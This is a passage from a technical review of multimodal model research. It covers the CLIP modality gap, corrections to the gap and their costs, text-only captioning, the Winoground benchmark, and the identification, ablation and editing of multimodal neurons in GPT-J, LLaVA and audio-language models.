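The first term falls as the image approaches its own caption, and the second falls as it moves away from captions in general. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Compromise*, argue that repulsion dominates because each image has one matching caption and N − 1 others. The number of captions does not establish this, because each push is weighted by the probability the model gives to that caption. These probabilities add up to 1, so the pushes together weigh exactly as much as the single pull. A displacement shared by all the captions therefore cancels out.

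Mager and colleagues offer a more convincing mechanism, which depends on the model's mistakes. If the model ranks the true caption first for one image and a wrong caption first for another, each by a similarity margin of 0.05, the losses at a temperature of 0.01 are 0.007 and 5.007, an average of 2.5. If the model squeezes its similarities together so that both margins shrink to 0.01, the average falls to 0.8, although the wrong caption still ranks first for the second image. At a temperature of 1, the same squeeze changes the average loss by less than 0.001. Squeezing the similarities puts all the captions in a tight cluster of their own, at nearly the same moderate distance from an image.

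*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) adds another proposed cause of the gap, an imbalance of information between images and captions, and notes that most of the explanations rest on numerical examples with few data pairs.

### Experiments that separate them

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed several suspected causes of the gap at once. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, so there was only one modality. They matched each of 2,048 COCO photographs with an identical copy of itself, so there were no wrong pairs. They used a fixed transformation to make the two sets of vectors overlap at the start, then trained the encoders until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier told the two encoders' vectors apart with 50% accuracy before training, which is chance level, and 100% afterwards.

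So the loss can create a separation where there was none, but the distance between the means grew only from 0 to 0.06. A classifier can separate two sets of points perfectly even when they almost touch. A CLIP model that Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned on real captions reached a distance of 0.66 on the same measure, so this experiment leaves most of CLIP's gap unexplained.

Mager and colleagues produced a gap of realistic size. They gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of differently distorted pictures of the same handwritten digit, at 14 temperatures from 0.01 to 1. At 0.01, the encoders' mean embeddings were 0.75 apart, and a classifier separated the two sets of embeddings perfectly. The distance fell steadily as the temperature rose, to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09. Above that temperature, the classifier did no better than chance.

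A low temperature is therefore enough to produce a large gap, at least with small encoders and simple pictures, even without separation at initialization or a difference between images and text. The cones that Liang and colleagues found are real and may determine which side each modality starts on, but their account of training as merely preserving an existing gap is incomplete. The number of dimensions also matters. When Fahim and colleagues trained CLIP with three-dimensional vectors on 1,000 real image-caption pairs, the gap closed.

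### Shrinking the gap can make classification worse

In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing the gap helps, as it should if the gap is simply a defect. They used ten image classification datasets and a linear correction introduced by Liang and colleagues. The correction subtracts a multiple α of the gap from each image vector, adds the same multiple to each text vector and rescales both to length 1. At α = 0.5, the mean image and text vectors coincide before the rescaling.

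As α rose, the gap shrank steadily. Accuracy rose slightly at first, then fell, and at α = 0.5 it averaged 15.1 percentage points below the uncorrected model's. A larger version of CLIP lost 10.5 points.

Multiplying out the corrected similarity shows why. Write g for the gap, x for the image and t_c for the caption of class c ("a photo of a cow"). Before the rescaling,

$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g)=x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\,g\cdot g$$

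For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for every class and cannot affect the choice. The third term differs between classes but is the same for every image. It adds a fixed bonus to each class's score, largest for the captions that point most strongly away from the image region. Suppose a photograph of a horse scores 0.30 for "horse" and 0.28 for "cow", and the bonuses per unit of α are 0.50 and 0.56. At α = 0.5 the scores become 0.55 and 0.56, leaving out the shared terms, so the predicted label changes to "cow". The label also changes to "cow" for every other image where "cow" was a close second.

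Sato and colleagues call a class that attracts too many images in this way a prediction hub. At the least accurate setting for each dataset, a total of 33,804 images moved from the correct class to a wrong one, and on average five classes per dataset received 67.2% of them. Two of the datasets have only ten classes, so five is half of their classes. Classes with a larger bonus tended to be assigned more images, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. When the researchers subtracted the bonus from the scores, predictions became less concentrated in every dataset, and most datasets recovered part of the lost accuracy. This result is much stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlation alone.

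The result applies to one way of closing the gap. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with several training methods and got very different outcomes:

| Training method | Distance between means | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss, learned temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| CLIP's loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Extra terms from Fahim and colleagues | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
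| Mixed batches | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |

Raising the temperature nearly eliminated the gap but ruined the model as a classifier. The extra terms, which reward close matching pairs and evenly spread vectors, improved classification in the experiments of Fahim and colleagues but worsened it here. With mixed batches, Mager and colleagues swapped the image and text vectors of 1% of the pairs, so the model sometimes had to tell an image from other images and a caption from other captions. This closed most of the gap and slightly improved accuracy. Two models with the same gap of 0.12 differ by more than ten points on ImageNet, so the size of the gap alone is a poor guide to a model's quality.

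### Tasks in which the gap matters

CLIP's loss never compares one image with another, so some researchers suspected that distances between images in its embedding space are unreliable, and they took the gap as a symptom of this. Herzog and Wang (2026) dispute this in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*. They argue that an image vector with d coordinates is fully determined by its similarities to d linearly independent captions, because these similarities give d equations in d unknowns. The image vectors in turn determine the distances between images. The distances are therefore not arbitrary, though this doesn't show that they are useful.

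To test usefulness, Herzog and Wang used tasks involving only images. They compared SigLIP, a Google model that learns from image-text pairs much as CLIP does, with SigLIP2, which adds an objective for images alone, and DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. The gap was nearly the same in SigLIP2 as in SigLIP, so the added objective hadn't removed it. In classification from 16 example images per class, averaged over 11 datasets, SigLIP reached 82.5%, SigLIP2 83.0% and DINOv2 78.2%. With one example per class, DINOv2 reached 59.6% and SigLIP 57.3%. The models learned from different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training objectives, but it does show that a model with a large gap can be very good at comparing images. Herzog and Wang acknowledge that they have not strictly disproved the suspicion, only the evidence for it.

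Grassucci and colleagues found that closing the gap helps a model group a mixed set of pictures and captions by subject. Finding a caption for a picture only requires ranking the right caption above the others, but grouping requires placing cat pictures near cat captions, and the gap keeps them apart. When the researchers looked up a caption's nearest neighbours in a space trained with CLIP's loss, they found only other captions. They then trained a model with extra loss terms that bring matching pairs together and spread different pairs out. On COCO, the gap fell from 0.47 to 0.03, and the clustering score (V-Measure, which compares the groups with known categories on a scale from 0 to 100) rose from 13.0 to 23.6. The share of captions retrieved correctly fell from 74.6% to 70.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that retrieval is mostly unaffected.

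Their own comparison also shows that a smaller gap does not always improve clustering. A model trained with a fixed temperature had a gap of only 0.12, but its clustering score was 12.99, almost the same as the 12.98 of the model with a gap of 0.47. Most of the gain on COCO must therefore come from something else that the new terms changed, perhaps the closeness of individual pairs, whose average cosine rose from 0.34 to 0.77. A test on a collection of videos gives better evidence that the gap itself matters, because only shifting the vectors of a trained model until the gap was zero raised the clustering score by 17.5 points.

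The findings fit together because the gap matters for some tasks and not others. Comparing images with each other uses only image vectors, so the gap is not involved. Choosing a caption for an image depends on how the captions rank, which a uniform gap does not change, though a careless correction can. The gap does matter when grouping images and captions together or using an image vector in place of a text vector, because both depend on the distance between the two kinds of vector.

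### Captioners trained on text alone

A captioner normally learns from images that people have described. Text-only training needs no such pairs. The captioner learns to reproduce a sentence from its CLIP vector, and after training it receives the vector of an image instead. If matching images and captions had the same vector, this swap would make no difference. Because of the gap, the image vectors come from a region of the space that was absent from training.

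Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, adjust the text vectors to resemble image vectors. For each coordinate d of a text vector e, they compute

$$e'_d=(e_d-\mu^T_d)\,\frac{\sigma^I_d}{\sigma^T_d}+\mu^I_d$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate, and the superscripts T and I stand for text and images. Suppose the coordinate averages 0.10 in texts, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and −0.05 in images, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A text value of 0.13 lies 1.5 standard deviations above the text mean, so it is corrected to 0.01, which lies 1.5 standard deviations above the image mean. The statistics come from separate collections of images and captions, so they don't have to be paired. The researchers also add a little random noise to the vectors to make the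 captioner less sensitive to the remaining mismatch.

Their system uses SigLIP2 as the encoder and the small language model GPT-2 as the writer. It also retrieves the four most similar captions from a store of about 16 million and gives them to GPT-2 as examples. They evaluated it on COCO with CIDEr, a measure of how many words and phrases a caption shares with human-written ones, in which rare phrases count for more:

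| Correction | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| None | 79.3 |
| Mean only | 102.2 |
| Mean and spread | 103.4 |

Almost the whole gain comes from shifting the mean. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to retrieval, since the system finds more relevant captions after the correction. Other results support this, as the system scored 101.6 when GPT-2 received retrieved captions without the image vector, but only 76.6 when it received the vector without the captions. The experiment therefore mainly measures how the gap disrupts the search for similar captions, and to a lesser extent how well a language model can use an image vector.

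To test the reading of image vectors more directly, Liu and colleagues, who had analysed the repulsion term, trained a version of GPT-2 to write captions from CLIP's text vectors, then gave it image vectors and no retrieved captions. CIDEr was 21.0 on the scale used above. Subtracting each modality's mean reduced the distance between the means by 97% but raised CIDEr only to 22.7. They concluded that the remaining problem is that the two sets of vectors are arranged differently around their means. To measure this difference, they subtracted the means, rescaled the vectors and computed the average cosine distance between matching pairs, which was 0.685 both before and after the correction.

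They then fine-tuned CLIP to give the two sets of vectors a similar arrangement. As they strengthened this objective, the remaining distance fell to 0.392 and CIDEr rose to 35.6, while ImageNet accuracy dropped from 62.6% to 52.6%. The remaining distance predicted CIDEr almost perfectly across the settings of their own method, but it is less reliable for other models. AlignCLIP, which another group trained from scratch to reduce the gap, had a smaller remaining distance than the original CLIP (0.550). Its CIDEr was only 11.2, so image vectors evidently have to be informative as well as correctly placed.

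### Captions with the same words in a different order

Even without the gap, similarity would not capture all of a caption's meaning. During training, the wrong captions for an image are mostly captions of unrelated images. To distinguish "a dog chasing a horse" from "a plate of pasta" and "two people on a beach", the model only has to detect a dog and a horse, not which one is chasing the other. The batch rarely contains "a horse chasing a dog", so the loss does little to train the encoders to distinguish the two. CLIPScore inherits this weakness and can give a high score to a caption that reverses who does what to whom.

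The benchmark *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model can tell apart captions that use the same words in a different order. Each of its 400 examples has two images and a caption for each, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model passes the text test if it scores the right caption higher for each image, the image test if it scores the right image higher for each caption, and the group test if it passes both.

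| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

CLIP does worse than chance on two of the tests, and its insensitivity to word order explains how. If both captions get nearly the same vector, the image that better fits their words scores higher for both, and the model fails. Random scores vary independently, so they sometimes favor the right image for each caption.

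That also means the group test can miss a small amount of knowledge. Suppose the first image scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.29 with the other, and the second image scores 0.34 with its own and 0.33 with the other. Each image scores higher with its own caption, but both captions score higher with the second image, so the model fails the group test. Yet the correct pairing has the higher total, 0.64 against 0.62. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, scored models on such totals and found considerably more ability in CLIP-like models than the usual scores suggest. They then trained models further on the pairings the models had chosen. With this procedure, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which writes text about images instead of comparing two vectors, became the first model to exceed the estimated human score on Winoground. The procedure relies on knowing that each image in a group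 belongs to exactly one of the captions, and a user checking a single caption does not have that information.

Changing the training data helps too. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP could pick an image's original COCO caption over four reordered versions. CLIP succeeded in 46% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Fine-tuning it with word-swapped captions as additional wrong answers raised this to 86%. Part of that gain may have nothing to do with the images, because many reordered captions are ungrammatical and a text encoder can learn to penalize them from the text alone.

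## Neurons that turn images into words in a language model trained only on text

CLIP learns from images paired with captions, so its training may explain why some of its neurons respond both to a thing and to its name. A language model trained only on text offers a harder test. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons in such a model that become active on part of a picture and make the model more likely to write a related word. They also called these multimodal neurons, but the text in their test is the caption that the model writes, whereas Goh and colleagues used lettering in the picture.

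### Two networks joined by one linear layer

The model comes from *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022), which connected several image encoders to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The method, called LiMBeR, trains only a single linear layer between the encoder and GPT-J. Schwettmann and colleagues chose the version with BEIT, an encoder trained to predict hidden parts of pictures, without labels or captions. GPT-J was trained without images and BEIT without text, so only the linear layer had learned from images and text together. With CLIP as the encoder, any link between images and words could have come from CLIP's own training.

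BEIT turns an image into 196 vectors, one for each patch in a 14 × 14 grid. The linear layer maps each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the size of a GPT-J input vector. The words "A picture of" follow, and GPT-J completes the caption. Since GPT-J's weights stay fixed, each neuron's output weights come entirely from training on text. The linear layer can help only by mapping the image to input vectors that activate useful neurons.

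Schwettmann and colleagues describe this model's captions as on par with those of the CLIP version, but the results of Merullo and colleagues contradict that:

| Image encoder | Language in its training | CIDEr-D on COCO | Captions naming the right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, random weights | none | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | none | 22.3 | 13% |
| ResNet | class labels | 36.2 | 43% |
| CLIP | captions | 54.9 | 59% |

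When the BEIT version named the wrong animal, it usually named a related one, about as close to the right answer as CLIP's mistakes. With four worked examples in the prompt, it answered 31.7% of questions about images correctly, compared with 37.0% for GPT-J without any image. GPT-J therefore receives mostly coarse information from BEIT, such as that the picture shows some furry animal, and its neurons are unlikely to respond to anything much finer.

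### Are the image tokens already words?

If the linear layer translated images into words, the image tokens would lie close to the vectors of fitting words in GPT-J's vocabulary. For 1,000 COCO images, Schwettmann and colleagues looked up the five vocabulary words nearest to each image token and used CLIPScore to measure how well they matched the picture. The average score was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors decoded the same way. GPT-J's captions scored 23.62, and nouns from human captions 27.89. (These figures appear to be cosines multiplied by 100, without CLIPScore's usual factor of 2.5.) For one patch in a photograph of a snowboarder, the nearest words were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the image tokens "do not encode interpretable semantics" and that the translation happens inside GPT-J.

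The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the image tokens do not lie near the vocabulary vectors of fitting words. The tokens must contain information about the picture, because GPT-J has no other source for its captions. A vocabulary vector is also an odd standard of comparison, because it represents a word before the model has processed any context, while an image token represents a patch that BEIT has already processed together with the rest of the picture.

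Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, therefore compared image tokens with words in context. They ran nearly 3 million short captions through a language model, stored the vectors of individual words at eight depths, and looked up the stored vectors closest to each image token. For a patch of a church tower, one of the closest vectors came from the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". Like the LiMBeR model, nine of their 15 models have a trained projector between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model. Three of the nine use DINOv2, which, like BEIT, was trained without text. They used GPT-5 to judge whether at least one of the five nearest words fitted the picture.

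Across all models and layers, 68% of the image tokens passed, compared with 32% using the nearest vocabulary words and 24% using the logit lens. In the nine models with frozen parts, the rate was between 60% and 85% at nearly every layer, including the input, and it hardly changed when a linear projector replaced the original three-layer one. The criterion is lenient, since one fitting word in five is enough and the word may refer to something elsewhere in the picture. But vocabulary words passed less than half as often under the same criterion, so the choice of reference vectors clearly matters.

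Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens at the input most resembled text vectors from the middle of the language model, typically layers 8 to 16, which a search through the vocabulary cannot find. The nearest vocabulary words fitted more of the tokens in models built on OLMo (34% to 62%) than in those built on Qwen2 (fewer than 20%). In three larger or more heavily trained models, even the new method missed a good deal at first, because a few text vectors were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension removed these hubs, and the pass rate in those models then stayed at roughly 50% to 80%. None of the 15 models combines BEIT with GPT-J, so the original result stands for that model, but it is no longer safe to infer from it that the tokens have no readable meaning.

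Some evidence favours translation inside the language model. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP to a frozen Gemma-2-2B by a linear layer. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the language model's text activations, so an image token that resembles text should be easy to reconstruct from a few SAE features. This became possible only around layer 18 of 26, where the descriptions of the most active features also began to match the picture. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports a similar contrast between a model's input and output. Cosine similarities between image tokens and their nearest word vectors were only about 0.1 at the input, while the words decoded at the output often fitted the image patch.

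The late match does not occur in every model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found it in two Gemma models, but in Llama-3.1-8B the image tokens failed to match text features at any layer. They then trained the projector with an added term that favors image tokens that are easy to rebuild from text features. With this change, the tokens matched from the first layer in every model, and the Llama model improved on most benchmarks. Where the match appears therefore depends on the projector's training as well as on the language model. A poor match at an early layer shows that image tokens are unusual as text vectors, but they may still contain plenty of usable information.

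In LLaVA, whose language model has itself been trained on images, the early layers seem to contribute little. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a version in which image tokens skipped the first layers and entered at layer 5, and the average benchmark score rose slightly, from 52.7 to 53.3. It rose even though image tokens appear to be translated gradually into words. For tokens lying on labelled objects, the exact label was among the nearest vocabulary words in about 2% of cases at the input and about 10% after layer 7. About 40% of all image tokens carried nothing specific to the picture and could be removed without harm, so an average over all tokens understates what the informative ones contain.

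Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process then Retrieve* that image tokens in Google's PaliGemma have their meaning from the start. Patches with related content already lie close together at the input. Overwriting the image tokens' states in layers 15 to 17 with their states from layers 2 to 4 hardly changed the output, whereas doing the same to text tokens changed it drastically. Neither result is decisive, because any good image encoder places related patches together, and the overwriting would also have little effect if the last layers took little information from the image tokens.

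LLaVA-NeXT provides better evidence that image tokens can carry usable meaning without resembling words. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the average of its image tokens and could identify the ImageNet class about as well as from dedicated image encoders. Adding the difference between two classes' average image tokens changed what the model described. When they pushed a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. Directions computed from the corresponding words worked no better than random ones, so the model uses directions that encode the class but differ from those that encode the words.

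### Scoring a neuron by its gradient

To find the neurons in GPT-J behind a caption, Schwettmann and colleagues took the first noun c that the model had written and gave each neuron a score at each image patch:

$$g = z\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z}$$

Here y_c is the noun's logit and z is the neuron's value at that patch, just before the nonlinearity. The score approximates the effect of ablating the neuron. Treat the logit as a function of z alone. Near the actual value of z the function is roughly a straight line, and following that line down to zero gives

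$$y_c(0)\approx y_c(z)-z\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z}$$

Removing the neuron lowers the logit by y_c(z) − y_c(0), which is therefore approximately g. GPT-J's nonlinearity maps zero to zero, so z = 0 means the neuron is inactive. If z is 3 and each unit of z raises the logit of "horse" by 0.005, the score g is 0.015.

One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all neurons at all patches, whereas real ablation would need a separate run for each. However, the linear approximation behind these scores can be wrong. Suppose the logit rises by 2 as z goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At z = 3 the gradient is zero, so the score is also zero, although removing the neuron would lower the logit by 2. The method of Dai and colleagues would detect such a neuron because it measures the gradient at 20 points between zero and the actual value.

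A second advantage of the gradient is that it includes a neuron's effects through later attention heads, which multiplying the neuron's output weights directly by the word vector leaves out. As in CLIP, a neuron at an image patch can affect the output only through those heads.

The scores are small. In the seven sample images for which Schwettmann and colleagues list the top 20 scores, the highest is 0.0214. A change of that size raises the odds of the noun, relative to a word the neuron doesn't affect, by about 2% (a factor of e^0.0214). In one of these images, 19 of the 20 entries belong to the same patch, probably because later heads take most of their information from that patch, which makes the gradient large for many neurons there. If so, a high score depends partly on where the neuron is active, not only on what it represents.

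### From output weights to words

To label a neuron, Schwettmann and colleagues multiplied its output weights by the unembedding matrix and listed the ten highest-scoring words. The list for unit 2019 in layer 14 includes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Many high-scoring neurons give only fragments. For example, the list for unit 15864 in layer 9, which is in the top 20 for five of the seven sample images, begins with "lihood" and a pair of programming symbols. The researchers therefore kept only neurons for which at least seven of the ten entries were English words of three letters or more. About half of the high-scoring neurons met this criterion.

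This filter selects readable words, whether or not they fit the picture. For one sample image the lists agree well, with "cars", "traffic", "chassis" and "automobile" near the top. For another, the five highest-scoring neurons favour words for young animals, birds, aircraft, boats and insects, as might be expected if BEIT supplies only coarse information. The labels also don't account for the attention heads between the neuron and the caption. Those heads transform what they copy, as Gandelsman and colleagues showed for CLIP, so the words that a neuron's weights favour may not be the words it ultimately promotes.

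To check whether the neurons' word lists matched the images, Schwettmann and colleagues took the best-matching list for each image. These lists had an average CLIPScore of 23.43, close to the 23.62 of GPT-J's captions, but the comparison favors the neurons because it sets the best of dozens of lists against a single caption. When the researchers paired the lists with the wrong images, the best match still averaged 21.74. The lists carry information about the image, and the difference of 1.7 points is the fair measure of it.

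Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28, much earlier than layer 18 of 26, where Venhoff and colleagues saw image tokens start to match text features in Gemma. The two results would be compatible even in the same model, because a neuron can add a word-like vector to an image token well before the token as a whole resembles text.

### Comparing active patches with object outlines

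A neuron that turns a pictured horse into the word "horse" should be active on the patches that show the horse. Schwettmann and colleagues arranged each neuron's 196 activations in the same grid as the image patches, enlarged the grid to the size of the image and kept the area where activation was above the 95th percentile. They compared this area with the outlines that annotators had drawn around objects in COCO. Their measure was intersection over union, which is the area inside both shapes divided by the area inside at least one. If a neuron's area covers 10 patches, the horse covers 12 and they share 8, the result is 8/14, or 0.57.

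In all 12 object categories tested, the high-scoring neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers. The quality varied a lot. In eight example images, the overlap for the combined map of the top neurons ranged from 0.13 to 0.68.

This comparison favored the selected neurons, because a neuron gets a high score only if it is strongly active at a patch that influences the noun, and such patches tend to lie on the object. A neuron that has nothing to do with horses could do well just by being active there. A second test avoids this problem by using new images. For each of ten ImageNet classes, the researchers picked the 20 neurons that most often scored highly on training images, then recorded their activations on validation images. The neurons were most active on their own class. Because the ten classes were chosen to be diverse, the test can't show whether a horse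 neuron distinguishes horses from cows.

### Removing thousands of neurons

The ablation experiment shows that the high-scoring neurons affect the caption. For every image in the COCO validation set, Schwettmann and colleagues set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, in steps from 50 to 6,400. Zeroing 6,400 neurons reduced the probability of the original noun by 80% on average. Zeroing the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it largely unchanged.

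GPT-J has 16,384 neurons in each of its 28 layers, so the share removed is

$$\frac{6{,}400}{28\times 16{,}384}=\frac{6{,}400}{458{,}752}\approx 1.4\%$$

That is a small part of the model but a very large number of neurons for one noun in one caption. If every neuron contributed equally, each would account for a loss of 0.0125% of the original probability. For comparison, Dai and colleagues lowered the probability of a fact in BERT by 29% with about four neurons.

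The loss is probably uneven, because some captions changed much sooner. "A man surfing on a wave" became "a man in a kayak on a lake" after the removal of 50 neurons, or 0.01% of the total. "A man and his horse" remained after 50 were removed but became "the soldiers on the road" at 100. "A cake with a message written on it" stayed the same until 800 were removed. The changes do not always build up steadily. "A dog with a cat" became "a lion and a zebra" at 100 neurons and returned to "a dog and a cat" at 200.

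These results support the claim that a set of neurons matters for a particular caption, but not that the word "horse" depends on a single neuron, since the smallest set that Schwettmann and colleagues removed had 50. Random neurons are also a weak control, because most of them have little influence on any caption. Removing the top neurons for a different picture would have been more informative. If that damaged the caption as much, the neurons would be important for captioning in general, as unit 15864 may be, and not for horses in particular.

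Some evidence also suggests that neurons are the wrong units. Rajaram and colleagues tried to rebuild their steering directions in LLaVA-NeXT from small sets of components. Twenty SAE features reproduced most of a direction's effect on the model's descriptions, and neurons gave a worse approximation.

### Does the finding extend to other models?

Schwettmann and colleagues studied a single model and left open whether similar neurons exist in others. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (October 2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues looked for them in models that take in sound, using a stricter test than a decoded word list. For a label such as "angry", they found the neurons whose activation was most elevated on angry voices compared with other emotions. They did the same for sentences such as "The speaker feels angry", and kept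 the neurons that appeared in both groups. In three models, matching sounds and sentences shared more neurons than mismatched ones.

Lin and colleagues then shifted the shared neurons' activations while the model processed a recording, using a difference computed from text alone, such as from "sad" to "happy". In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, this raised the rate of the target answer significantly more than shifting random neurons did for 35 of 48 labels. The shift could make Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% normally and 45% with the best random set. This method worked, whereas word-derived directions failed in LLaVA-NeXT. The reason may be that Lin and colleagues changed only neurons they already knew responded to both text and audio.

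Second, they set the shared neurons to zero and also checked unrelated tasks, a control missing from the GPT-J experiment. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing 1,618 neurons was enough to impair the recognition of emotions, while the other tasks were not impaired until about 72,000 were removed. Across the model's four tasks, the critical sets made up 0.2% to 0.7% of the feed-forward neurons, which is more than a thousand neurons per set. That share is smaller than in GPT-J, though it covers all the labels of a task at once.

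The third model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, is the closest to GPT-J with BEIT because its language model stayed frozen while an adapter learned to connect the sound. The evidence was weaker in this model. Steering beat the random-neuron baseline for only 7 of 24 labels, and removal was selective in two of four tasks, although one of these, recognising the speaker's gender, required removing only 317 neurons. The language models in the other two systems had been trained further on sound, which may have created or strengthened the shared neurons. But DeSTA2.5-Audio also uses a different language model and receives a written transcript of any speech. The transcript could explain the weak results for spoken language, but not those for animal sounds, which almost never come with one.

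## Finding and rewriting the neurons behind a word in a caption

The gradient score that Schwettmann and colleagues used on GPT-J needs a backward pass through the network. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score that needs only the forward pass the model already makes. Pan and colleagues kept the name "multimodal neurons" for neurons that directly raise the logit of a noun the model is about to write about a picture. They used the score to find these neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, then edited them to swap one word for another in the captions. InstructBLIP resembles LLaVA, except that a trained module condenses the picture to 32 image tokens before the language model receives it.

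### A neuron's direct share of the logit

Suppose the model has written "a white" and the next word will be "cat". The final vector at the last position is a sum of the input vector h⁰ and the outputs of the attention heads (A) and the feed-forward layer in every block l. Splitting each feed-forward output into its neurons gives, for the logit of any word w,

$$y_w=e_w\cdot h^0+\sum_l e_w\cdot A^l+\sum_l\sum_j a^l_j\,(e_w\cdot v^l_j)$$

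The contribution score of neuron j in layer l is a single term of the last sum:

$$s^l_{j,w}=a^l_j\,(e_w\cdot v^l_j)$$

Here a is the neuron's activation at the last position and v is its output vector, so this is the same quantity that Geva and colleagues derived for text models. For each noun in a caption, Pan and colleagues rank the neurons across all layers by this score and take the highest.

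The sum is exact except that it omits a rescaling step before the unembedding. However, each term captures only part of its neuron's effect. The score leaves out attention, which brings information about the picture to the last position. It also leaves out whatever a neuron does at the image tokens, because those positions aren't in the sum, and all effects through later layers. For example, a neuron that causes ten later neurons to write "cat" scores zero if its own output vector is at right angles to the vector for "cat".

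### Four tests that partly follow from the definition

To see whether the neurons stand for the right word, Pan and colleagues decoded their output weights into word lists, as Schwettmann and colleagues had done. For a photograph of a snowy church, the top neuron in LLaVA gave "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". The top neuron by gradient score gave fragments such as "dex" and "igung". Over 1,000 photographs, with ten neurons per noun, they compared the listed words with the noun using three automatic measures of similarity in meaning:

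| Model | Neurons chosen by | BERTScore | MoverScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | simple baseline | 0.236 | 0.664 | 0.086 |
| LLaVA | gradient score | 0.652 | 0.678 | 0.100 |
| LLaVA | direct score | 0.794 | 0.730 | 0.214 |
| InstructBLIP | simple baseline | 0.626 | 0.656 | 0.071 |
| InstructBLIP | gradient score | 0.339 | 0.663 | 0.089 |
| InstructBLIP | direct score | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.160 |

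BERTScore is erratic here. On this measure, the gradient neurons score far above the baseline in LLaVA and far below it in InstructBLIP, but they barely differ from it on the other two measures. The direct score ranks first on all three.

Pan and colleagues also shuffled the image tokens before the language model received them. In both models, more of the top neurons stayed the same under the direct score than under the gradient score. They then looked for neurons that recur across images of the same object. With five images, the share of common neurons among the top 100 under the direct score was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP. Under the gradient score, it was mainly under 10% and under 30%. To test specificity, they compared the top ten neurons' average scores for related and random nouns, which were 2.333 and 0.014 in LLaVA and 1.774 and 0.008 in InstructBLIP.

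Much of this follows from how the score is calculated. It multiplies a neuron's activation, which depends on the picture, by the product of two weight vectors. When that product is large, "church" ranks high on the neuron's word list, so choosing neurons by the score and then reading their word lists partly measures the same thing twice. The product stays the same when the tokens are shuffled or the picture changes, which keeps the ranking stable. For a random word, it is usually close to zero whatever the neuron responds to, so comparing "church" with "temple" or "castle" would have been a harder test of specificity.

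The activations at the image tokens are better evidence, because the score doesn't use them. In a photograph of a man in a yellow hat, LLaVA's top neurons for each noun were most active on the matching part of the picture. The activation map hardly changed whether Pan and colleagues used one neuron or averaged 1,000.

### Adding noise to the output weights

To test whether the neurons affect the caption, Pan and colleagues added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, to the output weights of the top five neurons for each noun. LLaVA had originally captioned one photograph "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". After they added noise to the "sky" neurons, LLaVA described a tree, possibly a palm, and no longer mentioned the sky. Noise in the "leaves" neurons removed the leaves from the caption but added a mention of Homosassa, Florida. Noise in the neurons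 for "tree" or "branches" produced gibberish, and noise in five random neurons did not change the caption.

As in the GPT-J experiment, random neurons are a weak control. Noise in a neuron's output weights has little effect when the neuron is hardly active, and only the high-scoring neurons were selected in a way that favors active ones. Equally active neurons with unrelated output weights would have been a fairer control. The gibberish also suggests that the edit damaged more than the word "tree", since a model that had lost only that word should still have produced a fluent sentence.

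### Replacing one word by another

The readable captions suggested that a calculated change might do what noise did by accident. The edit takes an old word, a new word and the top neurons for the old word. It changes only the output weights of these neurons. Their input weights stay as they are, and so do the attention heads, the projector and the image encoder. For each neuron, gradient descent searches for a change Δv that makes the following loss small:

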